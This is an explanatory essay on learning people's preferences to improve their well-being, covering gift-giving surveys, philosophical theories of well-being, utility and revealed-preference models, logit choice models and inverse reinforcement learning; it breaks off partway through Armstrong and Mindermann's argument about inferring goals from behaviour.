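# Learning individual preferences to improve well-being, and whose preferences should count

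## What preferences are and why helping people may require learning them

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or state of affairs above another, such as a quiet job above a well-paid one, or dying at home above dying in hospital. Philosophers and economists have long tied preferences to well-being, or what is good for a person in itself. On a common view, a person's life goes better for them, at least to some extent, when the things they prefer come about. Anyone who accepts this and wants to help someone else needs to find out what that person prefers. Economists do this by studying what people buy, and health researchers by asking patients which treatments or states of health they would rather have. Moral philosophers ask whether every preference deserves this attention, and what a helper should do when different people's preferences conflict.

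### Christmas presents as a test of guessing

Gifts can show how well people guess what others would like, because a gift's price can be compared with the value its recipient puts on it. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, made this comparison using two surveys of Yale undergraduates. He started from the textbook theory of consumer choice, in which a giver with $10 can at best buy what the recipient would have bought with it herself, provided she knows her own tastes and the goods on offer. A present she would not have chosen leaves her worse off than the cash would have. Economists call this shortfall a deadweight loss because nobody else gains what she loses.

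In January 1993, Waldfogel asked 86 economics students to estimate what their families and friends had paid for all their presents the previous Christmas, and what they themselves would have been willing to pay for the same things, leaving sentimental value aside. On average they estimated that the presents had cost $438 and said they would have paid $313. In March he asked 58 students, gift by gift, how much cash they would have liked just as much as the gift. This time the average totals were $509 paid and $462 in value. People usually demand more to give a thing up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel took the January answers as an upper bound on the loss and the March answers as a lower bound. He concluded that holiday giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of the gifts.

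Respondents to the March survey also said who had given them each present. The table shows Waldfogel's results, with the recipient's valuation as a percentage of the estimated price.

| Giver | Non-cash gifts | Value as % of price | % of these exchanged | % of all the giver's gifts that were cash or certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 31 | 98.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Partner | 8 | 91.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
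| Parent | 113 | 86.5 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| Sibling | 49 | 86.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Aunt or uncle | 24 | 64.4 | 20.8 | 14.3 |
| Grandparent | 15 | 62.9 | 13.3 | 42.3 |

Solnick and Hemenway (1996) made the main criticism three years later, in a comment also titled *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*. They suspected that economics students had given the answers their textbooks led them to expect, so they asked Harvard graduate students and staff, and members of the public, how much money would have made the recipient "equally happy". The average valuation was 214 percent of the price, even without five extreme answers. The median was 111 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015), so by either measure giving creates value.

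Principe and Eisenhauer (2009), in *Gift-giving and deadweight loss*, describe the debate that followed. Waldfogel replied that Solnick and Hemenway had asked about only three gifts per person, which encouraged people to think of their favourites. Ruffle and Tykocinski then found that people gave higher valuations when the question used the words "equally happy" instead of "indifferent". List and Shogren ran an auction in which 36 students could actually sell their presents, and obtained values of 121 to 135 percent of cost. Principe and Eisenhauer sent 105 students to check the prices of their presents. The students' guesses had been almost exactly right on average ($228 against $225), so ignorance of prices does not explain the loss. Gifts other than cash and gift cards still lost about 7 percent of their market price.

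The size of the average loss, and even its sign, therefore depends a good deal on how the question is worded. The differences between givers are more useful here because they come from a single survey with a single wording. Grandparents, aunts and uncles were much worse than friends at guessing what recipients wanted. Some of that gap may exist because recipients let affection influence their valuations despite the instructions, and the friends' figure is imprecise because two of their gifts were worth more than three times their price to the recipients. But the rates at which recipients exchanged their gifts, which record what people did rather than what they said, show roughly the same pattern.

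### Preference, desire, choice and well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, written "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y. It is comparative because it involves two objects, whereas a desire involves one. A couple may desire both a holiday and a new roof, but they need a preference between the two to decide which to spend their money on.

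Heathwood (2019) points out in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that the word "desire" also covers two different states. A person may want something in the thin sense of being disposed to act to get it, or in the fuller sense of finding it genuinely attractive. Someone who makes himself go to a tedious meeting wants to attend only in the thin sense. A helper who saw him attend and arranged more meetings for him would have mistaken the thin kind of desire for the fuller kind.

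Choice differs from preference because it is an action, while a preference, as most philosophers understand it, is a state of mind that helps to explain the action. People have preferences even where they have no choice, for instance about which lottery ticket wins. They also choose for reasons that hide what they would like. In the encyclopedia's example, a polite dinner guest named Erna takes no dessert when the bowl holds one last apple, but takes the apple when there is an orange beside it. Someone who saw only the first dinner might conclude that she does not like apples. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to the mind. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), criticises such definitions, as well as those that make every preference self-interested. His second criticism matters for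 anyone who wants to help, since a mother may prefer her daughter's comfort to her own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being, or welfare, as what is non-instrumentally good *for* a person. "Non-instrumentally" excludes things like money, which are good only for what they lead to. "For a person" excludes moral goodness. Donating to charity may be morally good, but whether it makes the donor's own life go better is an open question. Well-being can also be negative, as it is for a person in unrelieved agony.

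The word "satisfaction" can also cause confusion, because it can refer to a preference being satisfied or to a person feeling satisfied. In this literature, "preference satisfaction" always has the first meaning. A preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whatever the person feels. Suppose a woman wants a letter she has posted to reach her brother. If it arrives and she never hears of it, her preference is satisfied but she has no feeling of satisfaction. She might instead feel satisfied because a neighbour assures her that the letter arrived, when in fact it was lost and her preference is not satisfied. Theories of well-being differ on whether satisfying a preference does a person any good without the feeling.

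### Utility, as a ranking and as a measure of strength

Economists now represent preferences with numbers called utilities, which are higher for the options a person prefers. The older utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure, but early in the twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure, and that social scientists should make do with rankings.

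The simplest utilities are ordinal, which means that only their order carries information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the person likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, the person also likes C at least as much as A.

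Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, so their averages are meaningless. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes with utilities 2 or 4, and another to outcomes with utilities 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the ranking the same and raises the second average to 5, which makes the second toss look better. A helper who knows only how a person ranks the four outcomes therefore cannot tell which toss to offer.

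Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to get more out of preferences by adding gambles to the list of options. Offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with Cardiff as the prize and Amsterdam as the consolation, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. Say this happens at a chance of 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. The utility of the lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

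u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75

Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If the traveller had been indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 1/10 chance of Cardiff and a 9/10 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok would have scored only 0.1, though her ranking of the three cities would have been the same. These scores can guide a helper who has to decide under uncertainty. If the choice is between a certain trip to Bangkok and an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, the helper should book Bangkok, because the gamble scores only 0.5.

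The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, and the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is still three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Any two such scales for the same person differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. For the same reason, the numbers cannot be compared between people, since 0 may mean torment for one traveller and mild boredom for another.

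Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences between lotteries fit this arithmetic if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any three ranked options, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with the same probability and C otherwise.

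Many people violate independence. In a version of Maurice Allais's 1953 problem, they prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No set of utilities fits both preferences, yet neither looks foolish. It is also unclear what the utilities measure. A traveller who insists on a 3/4 chance of Cardiff before she will give up Bangkok may love Bangkok or may dislike uncertainty, and the method assigns Bangkok a utility of 0.75 in either case.

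### Three families of theory about well-being

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three families. Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of basic bodily pleasure. For a hedonist, if a writer dies happy, wrongly believing that readers love her novel, the mistake deprives her only of any further pleasure that real success would have brought.

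Desire or preference theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants, which is the constitutive view of preference satisfaction. On this view, the writer's life went worse than she believed in one respect, because she wanted readers to love the book and they did not. Some versions add up all the desires satisfied over a lifetime, others give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and others count only informed preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the popularity of these theories to welfare economics, since pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices can be observed and money provides a scale.

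Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are common entries, and some lists include autonomy. Perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, say these things are good for people because they perfect human nature, while other theorists think each benefits a person in its own way and needs no common explanation. How these theories judge the writer's case depends on what the list contains, for instance whether it includes achievement.

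### The argument for learning preferences

The case for learning people's preferences in order to help them has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Satisfying a person's preferences contributes to that person's well-being.
2. People's preferences differ.
3. A helper cannot read another person's preferences off the helper's own.
4. So a helper who wants to improve someone's well-being in this way must learn what that person prefers.

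Premise 1 is weaker than the constitutive view. A hedonist can accept it if people mostly enjoy getting what they prefer, and so can a list theorist who thinks people mostly prefer what is on the list. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is preference satisfaction but treat preferences as fallible evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that they have not yet shown that this evidence is reliable enough. The premise raises the questions of whether getting what one prefers does make one better off and which preferences a helper should set aside, such as those that rest on a mistake, concern other people's lives or result from hardship.

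Few people would deny premise 2, though it has limits. For example, a passer-by does not need to ask before pulling a child out of a pond. The premise becomes harder to apply when one decision affects many people, because someone must then decide whose preferences to count, how to compare one person's strong preference with another's weak one, and how to combine all the preferences into a single choice.

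The gift surveys bear on premise 3. Waldfogel found that recipients valued presents less as the age gap between giver and recipient widened, up to about thirty years, as one would expect if people buy what they would like themselves. Friends' gifts did well, but this is harder to interpret. Friends may have learned each other's tastes, or they may share them, in which case consulting one's own preferences works well enough among people who are alike. The premise is most likely to hold where the helper and the person helped live very different lives. It raises the question of whether to infer preferences from people's choices or to ask about them, and how far to trust either method.

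Helpers can sometimes avoid having to learn much about people's preferences by letting them choose for themselves. In the March survey, two in five of the grandparents' gifts were cash or gift certificates, which leave the choice to the recipient. A surgeon with an unconscious patient cannot do this, nor can a town that has money for only one park. Even when recipients can choose, giving cash is not always best. Waldfogel acknowledges that a giver can do better by choosing something the recipient has never come across. Trials are needed to test whether people end up better off when a helper learns their preferences and acts on them.

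## Does getting what one prefers make one better off?

A helper might care about someone's preferences for different reasons. On the constitutive view, well-being consists in getting what one prefers, so a woman who knows what her friend wants, and how badly he wants it, knows what would be good for him. On the evidential view, his preferences are only evidence of what would be good for him, so she should follow them when that evidence is good and look for other evidence when it isn't. She might also follow his preferences out of respect, without taking any view of what his well-being consists in.

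*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes how economists moved during the twentieth century from treating preference satisfaction as a sign of welfare to treating it as welfare itself. In 1920, Arthur Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. Because nobody could measure these directly, he proposed to measure them indirectly, through people's desires, in terms of money. In 1977, John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Suppose a man saves for years to buy a boat and then gets no enjoyment from it. For Pigou, the man's desire was a misleading sign of his welfare. On the later view, at least in its simplest form, he benefited because he got the boat he wanted.

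### The constitutive view

On the simplest version of the constitutive view, fulfilling any desire benefits a person, and fulfilling a stronger desire benefits them more. Most defenders count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. In Heathwood's example, a skier wants snow in the mountains only because she has a trip booked. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good.

Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* narrows the view further by dividing preferences into two kinds, following Heathwood's distinction between finding something attractive and merely being disposed to get it. In a case he takes from Hausman, Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Fanciullo calls her preference for water behavioural, because it takes the promise into account, and her preference for wine genuine, because wine is what attracts her. An economist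 who inferred Jill's welfare from her choice would conclude that the water made her better off. Fanciullo argues that asking what Jill would choose if she were perfectly rational would not help, since a perfectly rational person might still choose to suffer harm in someone else's place. He concludes that behavioural preferences are closely tied to choice, and genuine preferences to welfare. This makes the constitutive view more plausible, but it means economists cannot measure welfare just by observing what people choose.

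One of the few direct arguments that well-being depends on desire comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. He held that nothing can be good for a person in itself unless it is connected with something he would find somewhat appealing, at least if he were "rational and aware". Philosophers call this requirement internalism about well-being. Heathwood finds it hard to deny, because it seems impossible to benefit someone by giving her things that do not appeal to her and never will. Wanting something is an obvious way of finding it attractive, so internalism appears to tie well-being to desire.

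Internalism is too weak to support the constitutive view. It excludes benefits that could never appeal to a person, but it does not imply that whatever appeals to her is a benefit. Hedonists can accept Railton's requirement because nearly everyone finds pleasure attractive. Objective-list theorists can accept it too, if they argue that anyone who was rational and aware would find friendship appealing. Desire theorists could block that argument by dropping "rational and aware" from the requirement, but they would then have to hold that people cannot benefit from something whose appeal they have not yet discovered.

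The constitutive view looks stronger when compared with hedonism. In a thought experiment published in 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could simulate any experience so well that the user would take it for real. A person who plugged in for life could have all the pleasure of writing a great novel and being loved while lying in a laboratory. If only pleasure matters, her life would be as good as a life can be, but many people think it would not be. Desire theorists can explain this judgment by pointing out that most people want to actually write the novel and have the friends, and would do neither inside the machine. Heathwood adds the more ordinary case of someone who is familiar with pleasure but wants other things more. She is plausibly better off getting those other things.

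Hedonists can reply that a person may refuse the machine for reasons other than her own well-being, as a mother might to avoid abandoning her children. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant points out that the machine is a problem for every theory on which well-being consists entirely in states of mind, including some desire theories. These desire theories hold that well-being consists in believing that one is getting what one wants, which avoids the odd result that a person benefits from distant events he never hears about. But the machine could supply that belief as easily as it supplies pleasure. Desire theorists can use Nozick's example against hedonism only if they require the desired thing to really happen, whether or not they also require the person to know about it.

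Hedonists also appeal to intuition. Pain seems bad for people simply because of how it feels, and Plant finds it odd to suggest that it is bad only because it lowers their opinion of their lives. Heathwood answers hedonism with a dilemma about what makes an experience pleasant. If it is pleasant because the person having it wants to be having it, then the desire theory already explains why pleasure is good, and the hedonist has more or less become a desire theorist. If pleasure is instead a distinctive feeling that someone might not care about at all, then the hedonist must hold that it can benefit a person who is indifferent to it. It is hard to see how it could, and the claim conflicts with Railton's internalism.

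Objective-list theorists can point to knowledge and friendship, which seem good for everyone. Heathwood's explanation is that virtually everyone wants them. If people benefit from getting what they want, things that everybody wants will benefit everybody and look like objective goods. He then imagines a strange person with no interest in either. He finds it at least as plausible that knowledge and friendship would not benefit this person as that they would.

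Objective-list theorists can reverse this explanation. When people think about their own interests, they seem to want friends because having friends is good for them, whereas the desire theory implies that friends are good for them because they want friends. Philosophers call this a Euthyphro objection, after Plato's dialogue about whether the gods love things because they are good or things are good because the gods love them. Since nearly everyone wants friends, ordinary lives fit both explanations, and the argument depends on the unusual people who don't.

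Heathwood's example of an imaginary person favours the desire theory, but one from John Rawls favours the list theory. A gifted man's aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. It is hard to believe that his life goes better with every lawn he finishes. Some desire theorists hope that he would lose interest if he had full and vivid information about his other options, but Heathwood sees no reason he must. Others accept that the counting is good for him but say we can still criticise such desires on moral or aesthetic grounds. A hybrid theory, on which people benefit only from things that are both worth having and wanted, gives the more intuitive answer about both people. A helper who accepted this theory would need to learn what people prefer and judge whether it was worth having.

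The desire theory leads to a contradiction when a man hates himself and wants only to be badly off. If he is badly off, he has everything he wants, so the theory implies that he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so the theory implies that he is badly off. However, a helper is unlikely to meet anyone with just one desire.

### Satisfaction with life as a whole

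People have preferences about small things, such as what to eat, and about how their whole lives should go. Derek Parfit used the example of an addictive drug to show that the constitutive view gives different results depending on which of these it includes. Someone who takes the drug will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. If a life goes better the more desires it satisfies and the stronger they are, the addiction improves this person's life. Parfit preferred a version of the view that includes only "global" desires, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. He believed that few people would want to become addicted, even with a reliable supply, so on this version the addiction would not improve most people's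 lives.

Plant argues that this version is the same as a theory popular among social scientists, which holds that well-being consists in a person's own judgement of how her life is going overall. Researchers usually collect such judgements by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Plant suggests that a person can answer only by comparing her life with the life she wants. If so, being satisfied with her life overall amounts to having her desires about it satisfied.

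The philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguishes life-satisfaction theories from desire theories because life satisfaction is a state of mind, whereas the satisfaction of a desire is a state of the world. Someone who wants there to be cheese on the moon gets what he wants if an astronaut secretly leaves some there, but he feels no more satisfied. Plant replies that either theory can be framed in terms of states of mind or states of the world. L. W. Sumner, for example, defends a life-satisfaction theory on which a person who is satisfied only because she has been misinformed is not doing well.

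Plant then rejects the combined theory because, if each person has the final word on how well her life is going, she can make it go perfectly just by deciding that it is. The theory also implies that animals that cannot assess their lives as a whole have no well-being, so a man who set fire to his dog would not make the dog worse off.

Plant suggests that readers who still doubt that the theories are identical look for an objection that applies to only one of them. His own point about deciding seems to be such an objection. A woman can decide to rate her life at 10, but if she wants from life to raise healthy children, she cannot make them healthy by deciding that they are. The two theories give the same results only if people's ratings honestly reflect how their lives compare with the lives they want.

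When people do answer this way, a helper can use satisfaction surveys to find out whether they are getting the lives they prefer. According to Plant, answering the question takes thirty seconds or less, compared with about forty minutes for a detailed account of how someone felt the previous day. But from a low rating the helper learns only that something is wrong, and still has to find out what the person would rather have.

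### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson proposed the evidential view as a partial defence of welfare economics, including cost-benefit analysis, in which economists measure a policy's effect on welfare by what people are willing to pay. They thought the constitutive view could not support this practice, since people sometimes prefer what is worse for them because of false beliefs, and sometimes care about things other than their own good. They argued that economists don't need the constitutive view, because preferences reliably indicate what is good for people as long as people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them.

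In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch gives examples of how these conditions can fail. A mildly hungry woman who hands her sandwich to a famished stranger is not pursuing her own interests. Someone in an emotionally fragile state may misjudge what those interests are. Hausman's later version adds the condition that people have true beliefs about their options, which excludes a person who drinks from a glass without realising it contains arsenic.

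A helper who relies on this view must be able to tell when the conditions hold. Sarch doubts that even self-interested preferences are reliable, and Hersch explains why this doubt is hard to settle. To find out whether someone judges her interests well, an economist has to compare her judgement with what is in her interest. But Hausman wants economists to stay neutral between theories of well-being, and without a theory they seem to have nothing to compare her judgement with.

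Hausman replies that people know a good deal about well-being without having a theory of it. They agree, for instance, on what he calls platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off and enjoyment makes them better off. This raises the question of why economists need to study preferences at all if they can consult platitudes instead. Hersch suggests a charitable interpretation, in which economists use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation where people are good judges of their own interests. They can then trust people's preferences in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester for school uniforms.

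This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody can recognise good evidence of well-being without a theory. A cook can check a thermometer in iced water and in boiling water without knowing any physics. But if two thermometers agree in both and differ by five degrees in warm milk, those checks won't help her choose between them. Hersch's main objection to the evidential view is similar. Platitudes also support other measures of well-being, such as life-satisfaction surveys and objective measures like life expectancy. These are imperfect. Psychologists have found, for example, that people report being much happier with their lives as a whole just after finding a dime on a photocopier. But preferences go wrong too, and Hersch argues that when preferences disagree with another measure, the evidential view gives no reason to side with preferences.

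Hersch's clearest example is a study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman of patients undergoing a colonoscopy. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and evaluated the whole experience afterwards. These later evaluations, which Hersch treats as preferences, had almost no correlation with the procedure's length (0.03), but a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the pain at its worst moment and the pain over the last three minutes. Patients who judge this way will prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if the pain eases at the end.

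An economist who dismisses this preference as a misjudgment of how much the patients suffered is assuming that total suffering is what matters to their well-being. A patient might care more about the memory she will take away from the hospital. The economist would need a theory of well-being to call that a mistake, and the evidential view was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary. The view is therefore most useful where different measures agree, as Hersch accepts they do in many cases.

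### Following preferences out of respect

A helper can also have reasons to act on people's preferences that do not depend on whether doing so benefits them. Many people think a surgeon should accept an adult patient's refusal of an operation that would do the patient good, because the decision is the patient's to make. A democratic government might satisfy its citizens' preferences because it has a duty to carry out their will. Hersch mentions this duty, respect for autonomy, and some practical advantages; for example, preferences may be easier to measure than other things. He adds that none of this makes preferences a better measure of well-being.

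Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius extend the idea of respect to policies meant to improve well-being. In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), they argue that such policies should not assume any particular theory of well-being. They think governments should promote what the intended beneficiaries see as good for them, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for people who agree with Aristotle. They call this position pragmatic subjectivism. It is a rule for making policy, so an official can follow it while privately believing that well-being is the same for everyone.

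Haybron and Tiberius's pragmatic subjectivism gives more weight to people's values than to their mere preferences. Suppose a man watches television every evening but thinks it adds nothing to his life. An official who looked only at his preferences might offer him more channels. Haybron and Tiberius would have the official ask the man what he thinks makes his life go well, and perhaps offer him a place in a choir instead.

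People can be wrong about what makes their lives go well, so policies that follow their views may leave some of them worse off than other policies would. Plant, who is sympathetic to hedonism, acknowledges that justice or democratic legitimacy might still require governments to respect those views. Those reasons have less force for a private helper. Respect for a friend's autonomy is a strong reason not to stop him from doing what he has chosen, but a weaker reason to pay for it.

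### A painter who could become an accountant

Plant borrows Haybron's case of a struggling artist whose poverty and repeated rejections make her miserable. She would be happier as an accountant, but she judges that her life goes better as a painter. Suppose her aunt wants to do what is best for her niece and can pay for either a year's studio rent or an accountancy course.

If the aunt holds the constitutive view and considers only preferences about life as a whole, she should pay the rent, because her niece wants a painter's life. She might decide differently if she counts all of her niece's desires. Her niece also wants a warm flat and an end to the rejection letters, and a salary might satisfy enough of these smaller desires to outweigh the large one it frustrates. Heathwood notes that people can prefer a life that satisfies fewer of their preferences, and the niece may be one of them.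 If the aunt is a hedonist, she should pay for the course, provided she has good reason to think her niece would be happier. If she believes in an objective list, she will have to weigh her niece's achievements as a painter against her niece's misery, and a list alone does not provide a way to do this.

On the evidential view, before the aunt pays for anything, she needs to know whether her niece thinks painting is good for her or thinks art is worth suffering for, and whether her niece has a realistic idea of what accountants do. If the niece is thinking of her own interests and understands the alternative, her preference is evidence in favour of the studio. But her misery is evidence against it, and the aunt cannot weigh the two without deciding how much happiness matters to well-being.

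Respect for autonomy would lead the aunt to give her niece the money and let her choose. If the aunt followed Haybron and Tiberius instead, she would ask what makes her niece's life go well by the niece's own standards, and pay the rent if the answer was painting. But the niece might say that she would be better off as an accountant and still intends to paint, because her pictures matter more to her than her own well-being. By her standards, the course would then do more for her well-being, while the studio would do more for what she cares about most. The aunt would have to decide which of these to support.

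## Inferring preferences from what people choose

An economist with a year of supermarket receipts, or an engineer with a log of clicks, usually cannot ask people what they want and has to infer it from what they did. This requires a record of choices and an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The same record can support opposite conclusions under different assumptions.

### What a purchase shows

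Samuelson's proposal to define preference through choice grew into revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the second basket would have cost less, they infer that she strictly prefers the first, since she could have bought the second and spent the change on something extra. They infer nothing about baskets she could not afford.

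Now suppose the shopper spends $5 a week on apples and bread. In the first week apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys one apple and two loaves. In the second week apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys two apples and one loaf.

| | Cost of 1 apple and 2 loaves | Cost of 2 apples and 1 loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| Week 2 | $4 | $5 (bought) |

In the first week she turned down the basket with two apples, although it would have left her a dollar to spare, so she prefers the basket with two loaves. By the same reasoning, her second purchase shows that she prefers the basket with two apples, so no ranking of the baskets fits both purchases.

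Her purchases violate a consistency condition that economists call the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If a person's purchases show that she likes basket A at least as much as basket B, either directly or through a chain of other baskets (A over C, and C over B), the axiom requires that she never buys B when A would have cost less. In 1967 Sydney Afriat in effect proved that a finite set of purchases meets this condition exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of every good fits all of them. Economists can therefore test for consistency using only prices and quantities.

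A shopper who passes the test may still be acting on a false belief or buying for someone else, since such purchases can be consistent. Failures are also hard to interpret. The shopper with the apples and bread may have made a mistake in one of the two weeks, but the economist cannot tell which. If she had a guest in the second week who does not eat bread, she may not have made a mistake.

### Estimating strength from choices that vary

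People often choose differently between the same two options on different days. To allow for this, economists assume that a person chooses the option with the higher utility more often, but not always, and that the chance of choosing it grows with the gap in utility:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Economists call this the logit model. For comparisons between two options, statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually call it the Bradley-Terry model. One way to derive it is to suppose that passing moods and lapses of attention add a random amount to each option's utility every time the person chooses. The formula follows if these amounts have a Gumbel distribution.

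An economist who knows how often someone chooses each option can use the formula in reverse to estimate the difference in utility. Dividing the chance of choosing A by the chance of choosing B gives exp(u(A) − u(B)), so the gap in utility is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a man drinks tea on 75 percent of mornings and coffee on the rest. The odds are 3 to 1, so the utility of tea is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. If he drank tea on 90 percent of mornings, the gap would be about 2.2 units, and at 99 percent it would be about 4.6. If he never drinks coffee, the estimated gap has no upper limit.

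More observations also make the estimate more precise. If the economist saw the man choose tea on 75 of 100 mornings, a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.65 to 1.55 units. If the economist saw only four mornings and the man chose tea on three, the estimate would still be 1.1 units, but the economist could hardly rule out that he prefers coffee.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured strength of preference from choices between gambles. The logit model instead infers it from how consistently a person chooses, and its unit is the amount of randomness in their choices. A careful chooser will therefore appear to have stronger preferences than a distracted one who likes the same things equally well. The model can also exaggerate small differences. Nearly everyone would take $11 over $10 every time, just as they would take $1,000 over $10, so their choices alone would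 not show that they care much more about the second difference.

### When a third option changes the choice

The logit model extends to longer menus by making the chance of choosing each option proportional to the exponential of its utility. The ratio between the chances of choosing A and B then depends only on their utilities, so adding a third option doesn't change it. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, explains that the assumption lets a model describe choices among ten options with just ten utilities. Otherwise, the model may need a separate number for every possible ordering of the options, which means more than 3.6 million numbers.

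In the standard counterexample, a commuter drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The car and the two buses all have the same utility, so the model predicts that the commuter will use each on a third of days. But if he does not care about colour, he will still drive on half of all days and take each bus on a quarter, so the ratio of car trips to red-bus trips rises from 1:1 to 2:1. A city that relied on the model would wrongly expect the blue bus to reduce his driving by a third.

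A new option can also change what a choice means. Erna, the polite dinner guest, took the apple only when the bowl also held an orange. In the logit model, adding an option can only lower the chance of choosing each of the others, so no set of utilities explains her behaviour.

The Stanford slides use the example of academics choosing which papers to review. Someone who has already reviewed two similar papers is less interested in a third, and someone with a heavy load becomes less tolerant of marginal work. A model can account for this by subtracting an amount from a paper's utility for each paper the reviewer already has. This describes behaviour better, but each correction requires more data, and the researcher has to know which circumstances to correct for.

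### Inferring goals from sequences of actions

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns which actions maximize a numerical reward that its designers chose. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed actions and infers the reward that would explain them. This is useful because people often do things only for what they lead to. For example, a driver who turns left at a junction is probably doing so to reach a destination, not because they like left turns.

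*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how the method developed. The earliest algorithms looked for the reward under which a person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers later switched to applying the logit model to whole sequences of actions, so that the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

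Suppose a woman walks home through a park on 75 percent of evenings and along a main road on the rest, although the park route takes ten minutes longer. Her choices between other routes show that each extra minute lowers a route's value to her by 0.1 units. The park route therefore loses 1 unit for the extra time but is still ahead by about 1.1 units, so the park itself must be worth about 2.1 units to her.

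If the park closed, an app that only copied her habits would have nothing to suggest, but one that used these estimates could recommend an equally green canal path, provided it took less than 21 minutes longer than the road. Armstrong and Mindermann give this ability to handle new situations as one reason to learn a person's goals instead of imitating their actions.

Economists had worked on a similar problem before. In 1987 John Rust estimated the costs that a maintenance manager in Madison, Wisconsin, appeared to weigh when he decided each month whether to replace a bus engine. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists usually try to recover people's objectives from data, while engineers usually take the objective as given and look for the best way to pursue it. Inverse reinforcement learning, like the economists' work, tries to recover objectives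 from data.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

These methods all assume that people are at least roughly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a goal, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning and biases, and the observer sees only the behaviour it produces.

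Suppose a planner p with goal R produces the behaviour that the observer sees. Let −R be the goal with the sign of every score reversed, and let −p be a planner that reverses whatever goal it has and then does what p would do. With the goal −R, the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

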